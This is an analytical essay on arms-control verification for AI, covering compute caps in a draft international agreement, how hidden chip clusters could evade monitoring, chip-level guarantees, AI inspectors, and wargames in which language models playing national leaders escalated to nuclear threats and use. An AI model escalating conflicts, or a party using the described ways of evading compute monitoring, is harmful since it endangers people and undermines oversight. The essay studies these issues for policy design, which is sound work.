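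Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a deal that failed. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count.

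These cases show that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but not how often it does. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can give the risk of foreign spying as its objection. Domestic politics also affects whether rivals negotiate. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty to make rivals willing to negotiate.

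### Two tests for a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and proposes two tests of how hard each one is to limit. The first is whether observers can tell military from civilian use. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need to get closer. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks, but inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products.

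Limits are easiest to agree on when a technology passes both tests. If it passes only one, a carefully designed agreement may still work. A technology fails both if it looks the same in military and civilian use and is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Inspectors would have to look closely at things no government wants to show them. States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology Vaynman and Volpe place there, including drones, cyber weapons and modern military satellites.

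A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles, partly because missiles still looked too much like space rockets. The later move to underground silos removed that obstacle and helped make the first limits possible.

In the table below, the entries on nuclear material, missiles, satellites, cyber weapons and drones follow Vaynman and Volpe. The other entries and the whole last column are judgements based on the same tests.

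| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What an agreement could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Often not | Narrowly | Amounts of uranium and plutonium at a few large plants |
| Long-range missiles | Yes | Narrowly | Number of launchers |
| Satellites that could track missile trucks | Rarely | Widely | Visible tests of related weapons, but hardly the satellites' purpose |
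| Engineered diseases | Rarely | Narrowly in armed forces, widely in medicine | Whether DNA companies screen their orders |
| Mirror bacteria | Only late in the work | Hardly at all | Public funding and publications, but not a secret laboratory |
| Cyber weapons | No | Very widely | Little beyond the reporting of incidents |
| Autonomous drones | Rarely | Very widely | Stocks of large drones, but not their software |
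| AI models | No | Very widely | The chips and data centres that train them |

DNA screening is a limit that is easy to check, even though the technology behind it is hard to check. Inspectors could order harmless sequences that the rules require a company to flag and see whether it flags them, while learning almost nothing else about the company.

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They reject an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. To check what a model was for, inspectors might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how armed forces used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore prefer an AI cartel that keeps military systems recognisable.

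They are probably right about finished models, but their study of 24 technologies does not directly test their claim about AI, because it left out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Whether a limit can be checked also depends on which part of AI it covers. A file of model weights fails both tests, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house them.

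### One ban with inspections and one without

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors watch the members destroy both, and visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there. Members declared 97 factories and have destroyed most of them. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, though none has ever done so.

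Chemical plants are everywhere, but armed forces keep chemical weapons in specialised units, so the inspections reveal little about the rest of a country's military. A useful stockpile is also bulky and depends on chemicals that inspectors can list and track. Even so, Syria joined the convention in 2013, kept part of its arsenal and used nerve gas again in 2017. The inspections are also only part of the reason for the convention's successes. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that most successful bans cover weapons of limited military value, and that states have given up chemical weapons partly because they feared retaliation in kind.

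The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union helped found it, then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

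Inspections would have made this programme harder to hide, but they work less well against biological weapons than against chemical ones. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a country that has destroyed its stock can regrow it from a small sample. Governments spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would expose biodefence and drug-company secrets without catching cheats, which is almost exactly the transparency-security trade-off.

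The convention still has no inspections. In December 2022 its members set up a working group that discusses verification among other things, but the group needs consensus to act. The next full review is due by the end of 2027. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not say what the system would inspect. A modest first step would be to check declared laboratories and DNA companies. This would make it harder for a government to use civilian laboratories as cover, though it would not find a well-hidden military programme.

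### Counting chips and training runs

For AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written the most detailed set of limits. This is the draft agreement from MIRI, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition against the development of superintelligence. It measures training by the number of operations, or elementary calculations, that the chips perform:

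- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- No one may add more than 10²³ operations of further training to an existing model.
- Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s has to be in a declared and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

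The cap of 10²⁴ operations is low. DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised Washington in January 2025, took about four times as much computing. Capping computing was the second choice, after limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

New chips are the easiest part to monitor. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. Finding the chips already in use is harder, and the agreement gives each country 120 days to do it.

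At a declared data centre, inspectors could use cameras and measure electricity consumption and network traffic. Training a model across many chips requires much faster connections between them than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

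A cheat would probably keep away from declared sites. Suppose that someone hides 16 H100s and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second out of each. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they reach the cap after

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic and arrive at two years. In either case, a hidden cluster of the permitted size is a slow way to break the rules.

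Larger clusters are much faster. The table uses the same speed per chip and the paper's estimates of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find. The third column shows how long training an equally capable model would take after two years of improvement in algorithms.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach the cap | Time with algorithms two years better | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 7 months | Very hard |
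| 100 | 10 months | 1 month | Hard |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 3 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 hours | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 46 minutes | Easy |

The most worrying clusters have between 100 and a few thousand chips, which is enough to reach the cap within months or weeks but may be too few for intelligence agencies to notice. A cheat could also link several small clusters over the internet. Ten groups of 16 chips would reach the cap in six months if the connections caused no delay, so the draft also bans research into training across separate sites.

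Very large clusters pose a different danger, because a country could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. A data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the cap in less than a day. Building a superintelligence would take longer, if existing methods can do it at all, but the other members would have to decide quickly how to respond. Keeping chips in a few known places would make them easier to disable, which is one reason the draft requires it.

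### What better algorithms do to the cap

According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could train a model in seven months that would take five years with today's methods. A patient cheat would therefore delay training, because starting in 18 months with better algorithms would let it finish about two and a half years from now instead of five.

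To keep hidden clusters equally harmless, the coalition would also have to cut the permitted size by two-thirds every year, from 16 chips to about 5, then to fewer than 2, and after three years to less than one. By then the rules would apply to single chips, and later to home computers, which the authors do not think governments should monitor. A sudden breakthrough could be worse. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, delivered about two years of progress at once.

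The cap on further training is even weaker. Sixteen hidden chips would be enough to reach it in six months, and that training could start from the best open-weight model instead of from scratch.

The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training. It says governments could check this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, and scientists in free countries would resist it. This approach also assumes that people do the research. According to the draft, the models that existed in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence. A year later, Claude was already leading some of Anthropic's research. Inspectors would now need to know what the declared chips were being used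 for, as well as whether they were training a model, and this could mean reading the work of companies and armed forces. That would bring back the trade-off that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead, and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. The worked example suggests that chip limits could gain several years if states acted early and found most of the medium-sized clusters, but much less time if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

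### Guarantees built into the chips

Inspectors might need to see less if chips could report how they were used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed case that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could confirm that the chip had not been used in a large training run, without revealing what it had been used for. It could also enforce a rule by blocking forbidden work, even if the chip were stolen.

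Both sides would have to trust the design. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards, and China would fear something similar here. Each bloc could make its own guard processor, with every chip carrying both. If the two disagreed, the chip would lock. This might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent, which is small compared with the cost of an arms race.

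The factories would need watching as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining one in every thousand finished devices. If a country slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 100 altered devices it would be only 10 per cent, and with 16 less than 2 per cent. Sampling could therefore discourage a large secret cluster but not the theft of a single powerful model, for which one altered device might be enough.

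Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that such hardware could support. One is a balance-of-power guarantee, which would keep any one state from getting too far ahead in AI. The hardware could enforce a cap on training, or each bloc could hold a licence that the other's chips needed to keep running. The licences would work like MAIM but without missile strikes, since a country that was falling behind could stop the leader's chips and demand negotiations. They would carry the same risk of blackmail as any remote off-switch.

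Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader can advance but promises that its AI will not threaten other countries' survival, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leader would much prefer this kind of guarantee, but it is far harder to check. A treaty can restrict known technologies such as missile defences, but it cannot list ways of finding submarines that AI has not yet invented, so inspectors would have to follow the leader's entire research effort. After such a discovery, the weaker state might have little power left to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have bargaining power.

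The same processors might confirm that a drone needed a person's approval before it fired, which would help back up the American and Chinese statements about human control. But a chip can't easily detect whether it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying a parcel or a bomb. An army could also replace the chip when war began.

Scher and colleagues think that chip controls that could resist a capable government are still two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be present at the data centres, or the owners would have to switch off the chips.

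### AI as inspector or arbiter

A country could erase an AI inspector after each visit, so the inspector wouldn't carry away secrets as a human would. The two sides could agree on a model, let it read the full records of a data centre on a computer with no outside connection, and allow it to report only one word, "compliant" or "violation". If this worked, it would make it possible to check software without revealing its secrets, as the neutron detector did for missiles. The AI could also read far more than any team of people.

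Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the model, that it was trying to do the job, and that the inspected side could not fool it with false records. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for looking inside AI systems cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, since anyone with the right training can repeat a neutron measurement.

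Errors would also add up. If an AI inspector reviewed 10,000 records a year and wrongly flagged one honest record in 1,000, it would raise about ten false alarms a year. If each were made public, the agreement might not last long. It would be better to have people from both countries recheck each flagged record, without access to the others.

An arbiter that judged disputes or recommended responses would have more power, and the evidence gives less reason to trust one. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played the leaders of countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A later study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. These models are now old, and people who play war games escalate too, so the results do not show that AI would always judge badly. But the results are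 still a good reason to limit AI to finding facts and leave the response to governments.

### Whether to attempt AI arms control at all

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for an American research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. They expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts and officials would make the United States comply. They add that because China is behind, any rule that slowed the leader would help China even if it didn't cheat. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and looks the same doing either. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips, software and expertise to its adversaries.

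The historical cases they cite support a narrower conclusion. The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of a ban without inspections. The Treaty of Versailles failed because other countries knew about Germany's violations and would not act, a problem that better inspections would not have solved. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need to decide in advance how they would respond to a violation.

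The argument that nothing can be counted is right about the use of a finished model, but much less so about training. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on chips, including those already sold and those that customers use over the internet. To enforce such controls, the United States would have to know where the chips were and who was using them, and Scher and colleagues' plan depends on the same information. The article's examples of smuggled chips show that this is difficult. But smuggling is as much a problem for export controls as for a treaty, and under a treaty Chinese officials would at least have agreed to inspections.

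Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, made the case for AI arms control at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that agreements between enemies helped to limit nuclear danger, and that AI researchers now have to help develop ways to check military AI because diplomats cannot do it alone. But they concede to sceptics that companies lead the development of AI, that the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and that no test of an AI system is as dependable as a radiation detector. They even accept that it may be too early for AI arms control.

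For now, they favour confidence-building measures, which make rivals more open with each other without limiting what either may build. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether to invest in better inspection methods than about what inspectors can check today. Dodge and Hochberg regard any such effort as a trap. An analysis in War on the Rocks is more hopeful about the historical record, arguing that arms control is possible even in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

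The case for developing verification is stronger than the case for signing strict limits now. Developing verification commits nobody to a bad treaty. If the work fails, the United States will have lost little, and better ways to track chips would still help it enforce its export controls. Strict limits are harder to justify because nobody has shown that inspectors could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. The two governments could test this by each hiding a cluster of that size on its own territory, telling the other roughly where to look, and timing the search.

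## Testing and revising an agreement as technology changes

A limit may become ineffective even if inspectors can check compliance. For example, a fixed cap on AI training loses its effect as algorithms improve. Limits on navies and missile forces became outdated in much the same way.

### Battleships, then cruisers

In February 1922 five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A new battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody would start building one for ten years. In return for Japan accepting a smaller share, Britain and the United States promised not to add fortifications at several Pacific bases, including Hong Kong, Manila and Guam.

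The pause in battleship building held, but competition moved to other ships. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but did not limit the number of cruisers. Few existing cruisers were that large, so the limit became the standard design and navies raced to build to it. A conference on the problem failed in 1927. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, finally limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. Navies also turned some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, a type of ship that later made battleships obsolete.

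The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required a conference after eight years to consider technical change, and any party could ask for one sooner if its security had changed. But Japanese planners thought they needed a fleet 70 per cent the size of America's, and the treaty allowed them 60. By a common rule of the time, a fleet's fighting strength grew with the square of its size, so 60 per cent of the ships meant 36 per cent of the strength, and 70 per cent meant 49. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. The limits ended on 31 December 1936, and Britain began building two battleships the next day.

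Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, new technology shifted the naval arms race to cruisers. A better review clause would probably have helped the parties address the cruiser buildup sooner. It probably would not have kept Japan from leaving, because the grievance that ended the treaty was about status and security.

### Launchers, then warheads

SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of May 1972, froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years. It did not limit warheads, and the United States was already fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. Together, these 1,046 missiles could strike about 6,600 targets, while the missiles they replaced could strike only one each. The Soviet Union followed with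 missiles that carried up to ten warheads.

Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more tempting without breaking the agreement. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten, it would need only 200 and could keep 800 in reserve.

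Negotiators had capped launchers because satellites could count them, but satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but never approved by the US Senate, tried to solve this problem by counting each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads tested on its type.

The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two sides cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty had no expiry date. A Standing Consultative Commission discussed doubtful cases in private. The two sides also agreed to discuss limits on any future defences based on new physical principles.

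Despite that foresight, a dispute arose in 1985, when the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of such defences in space, which earlier American governments had taken it to forbid. In the 1990s negotiators spent about four years separating banned defences from permitted short-range ones, partly by the speeds of the interceptors and their test targets. Their agreement never came into force. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by renouncing START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the most destabilising kind of offensive weapon.

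### What followed New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile of their choice, which closed the gap in SALT I, a treaty that limited launchers but not warheads. A joint commission met twice a year, and either side could bring up new kinds of weapons there. But Russia's Poseidon torpedo stayed outside the limits, and each bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried.

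Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments used the only extension the treaty allowed in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia's envoy in Geneva accused the United States of being ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report on Russian state media. By late September the Kremlin said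 talks should have begun "yesterday" because experts would need a long time to finish them (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

The envoy had an interest in blaming Washington, but adding warheads is the fastest way to exceed the old limits. The United States still has about 400 Minuteman III missiles, each now carrying one warhead. Putting two more on half of them would add 400 warheads without any new missiles.

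On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it had no timetable. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but the five original nuclear powers had affirmed the same words in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

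A three-way treaty would bring back the problem of ratios. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. A freeze would fix a ratio of about eight to one against China, worse than the one Japan rejected. An equal ceiling at the New START level would let China expand. President Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. The Arms Control Association points out this omission, which may not signal a change of policy.

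### What each design choice costs

Limits on hardware are easy to check by counting, but they weaken as people find ways to get more out of each ship, missile or chip. Limits on effects last longer. For example, a ban on building AI that can help make a biological weapon would still make sense after a breakthrough in algorithms. However, the parties would have to agree on a test, and tests of AI go out of date quickly. The ABM Treaty combined the two approaches by banning any defence of a whole country and capping interceptors. An AI agreement could likewise use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models developers may release.

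Standing technical bodies can settle misunderstandings before they become public accusations, but cannot make a government give up something it wants. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar in a prohibited location, and the Standing Consultative Commission could not resolve the matter. The Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later.

Reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. MIRI's draft agreement relies on an estimate that training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow 243 times as much effective training after five years, the usual interval between reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only 1.7 times as much after six months. Frequent reviews keep the limit current but give opponents more chances to reopen the whole bargain.

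An expiry date makes it easier for a cautious government to sign an agreement, but New START shows that the date can pass with no talks under way. The Washington treaty's rule was safer because the limits would have continued after 1936 if no government had given notice to end the treaty.

The notice period for withdrawal should be longer than the other parties need to respond. Six months was tolerable for missile defence, because the United States did not install its first new interceptors until 2004. The same notice would be nearly useless for AI if inspectors left on the first day, because a large data centre could then exceed the draft agreement's cap within hours. Inspections and limits would have to continue until the notice period ended. A longer period gives more protection, but a government that fears a rival's secret progress may refuse to sign an agreement it cannot leave quickly.

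### Why adjustable limits cause disputes

Parties that adopt an adjustable limit to deal with changing technology have to agree on each change. In 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty with an "escalator" clause, which allowed them to exceed the 35,000-ton battleship limit if a country outside the treaty did. In early 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships. Japan refused to say, and that June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They had guessed correctly, as Japan was building ships of more than 60,000 tons, but the clause would have released them from the limit even if they had been wrong.

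With AI, states could dispute even the measurements used to revise an agreement. Suppose two states agree to lower a cap of 10²⁴ operations as algorithms improve. After three years, one says efficiency has doubled annually, so the cap should be 1.25 × 10²³. The other says it has quadrupled annually, so the cap should be about 1.6 × 10²², an eighth as high. A state with many chips but ordinary algorithms would prefer the higher cap. The best evidence might also be secret, because a laboratory with a much better method would have to reveal that method to prove the cap was too loose.

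Technical evidence can narrow such disputes but rarely ends them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute about when better training methods have made a computing limit obsolete. Opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable loophole as proof that nobody can verify it. Demands for more intrusive checks would then make the inspected side more afraid of spying, and it would offer less access.

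Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods jointly before they take fixed positions. The group of scientists that did this for nuclear tests took two decades, so a similar group for AI would have to work in short cycles. He also warns that some models become more capable without new training if they reason for longer during use. A limit on training therefore cannot work permanently, even if the parties keep adjusting it.

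The default rule for the cap matters as much as the formula for setting it. If the cap stays fixed until both sides agree to lower it, the side that benefits from more efficient training can block any reduction. If the cap instead halved every year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and efficiency tripled annually, the permitted amount of effective training would grow about 3.4-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold under a fixed cap. However, the schedule may eventually forbid harmless medical or commercial models, and their developers will press for exemptions. A compromise would let a technical commission change the cap by up to a factor of two each year and leave larger changes to governments.

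### Limits set before the weapon exists

Revision would be less of a problem if states could agree before anyone depended on the weapon. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) uses "anticipatory arms control" to mean restraint that begins before a technology has taken a military form or become hard to restrict. The campaign against mirror life is an example.

Earlier attempts to control a technology before it matured have a mixed record. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft for five years. Germany, France, Russia and Japan did not sign the 1907 renewal, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses a study that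 found his success limited or ambiguous. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has done better, probably because missiles on the ground did the same job. But it may now be under strain, since the United States accused Russia in 2024 of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Early bans seem to last while the weapon offers little advantage, which is a bad sign for agreements on AI.

The role of companies is new in the proposal by Shaw and colleagues. Leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules, and they decide whether and how to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. In April 2026 more than 100 experts from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including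 that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help govern risks in advance. Several leading companies and some states have endorsed the need to continue the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

The principles contain no thresholds or penalties, so a company can endorse them without committing to much. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Competition also gives companies a reason to relax their safeguards, as Brundage warned. Dodge and Hochberg's objection that limits favour whoever is behind would apply here too.

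Laboratories, unlike diplomats, could give notice of a dangerous ability when they first measure it. If governments reviewed the agreement once a year, they would discuss a new ability six months after it was found, on average. With reviews every five years, the average delay would be two and a half years. Requiring laboratories to report certain test results within days, and holding an emergency review afterward, would remove most of that delay. The requirement would need the force of law, because the company with the most alarming result would also have the most to lose by reporting it.

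### Rehearsing a crisis with people

Governments can look for weaknesses in an arrangement by acting out a crisis in advance. RAND has done this on the largest scale. Girven describes 52 two-hour runs of nine AGI scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Table-top exercises are good at revealing what people lack when they have to decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. The players most needed to know who or what was responsible, and they wanted rapid-analysis tools and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began. In another exercise in the series, about rival national AI projects, an American company announced that it had reached AGI, and the players had to judge whether such claims were true (RAND's *Infinite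 Potential* report on that exercise). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers three exercises with 15 to 20 senior officials each. International negotiations proved too slow for the crisis, and governments depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. An agreement that relied on emergency talks or voluntary disclosure would have failed for the same reasons.

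*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies over many imagined years. International agreements often emerged, but players struggled to make them robust. The findings are based on the experience of the people who ran the games, so they show recurring patterns, not how often real agreements would fail.

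Researchers can also run exercises as experiments. In early 2023 the Washington think tank CSIS put players with at least ten years of national security experience through a simulated nuclear crisis. It randomly varied what they knew about the rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on their strategy. The result is mildly reassuring, but the players were imagining AI as it looked in 2023, and a small trial can miss a real effect.

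No exercise can reproduce the fear of a real nuclear crisis, and whoever writes the scenario decides which dangers it includes. War on the Rocks argues that exercises are useful mainly for showing how and why players make their decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards essential. To test an agreement, organisers could give players its text, announce a breakthrough that makes its main limit obsolete, and time how long they take to agree on a new limit.

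### Rehearsing a crisis with AI

Language models can play far more games than officials have time for. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

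No model in the simulated crises chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Accounts differ on what the best-known figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes it as the share of games with nuclear threats, whereas *It's so over*, a blog post about Payne's summary, says that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games. The post adds that three quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Actual strategic attacks were rare.

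Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. Claude won all of its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of those with a time limit. It had seemed passive, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. A treaty's expiry date is also a deadline, so anyone who plans to let AI advise on a treaty should test how it behaves as that date approaches.

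The study is much weaker evidence of what states would do. It covered only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three that played. Every game ended with a winner, so a model gained nothing by settling for a draw. In another experiment, reported by War on the Rocks, AI players avoided escalation in two runs, which suggests that the set-up matters a great deal.

AI players are more useful for comparing two versions of an agreement under the same conditions. Suppose a longer notice period would cut the share of games in which the agreement collapses from 40 to 30 per cent. Researchers would need about 350 games with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Officials could not feasibly play that many games, but a program could do so in hours. The result would be precise for the models and prompts used, but would only suggest which clauses deserve a trial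 with people.

### Signs that an arrangement is settling or coming apart

| What to watch | Settling | Coming apart |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Rivals propose to count them under the existing limits | Competition shifts to whatever the limits leave out |
| Accidents and breaches | Governments report their own and explain them | Rivals learn of them from spies or the press |
| The technical commission | It meets on schedule and closes cases | Governments cancel meetings or use them to make speeches |
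| Meaning of the text | Both sides record shared interpretations | One side announces a new reading that frees its own programme |
| Spending | Money goes to protection and inspection | Money goes to designs that only make sense after the limits end |
| Expiry | Experts begin work on a successor years ahead | Leaders promise a better deal but appoint nobody to negotiate it |

These signs can appear long before an agreement legally ends. New START's inspections stopped six years before the treaty expired, and Japan had begun designing its giant battleships before the Washington limits lapsed. A single bad sign may have an innocent cause. The New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the failure to resume them afterwards was a stronger sign of trouble.

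If the three governments name negotiators, set dates and start exchanging data on their forces again, that will be early evidence that the dialogue announced in Shenzhen may lead to limits. If the United States and Russia add stored warheads to their missiles while China keeps building its arsenal, a three-sided arms race will have replaced the old limits.
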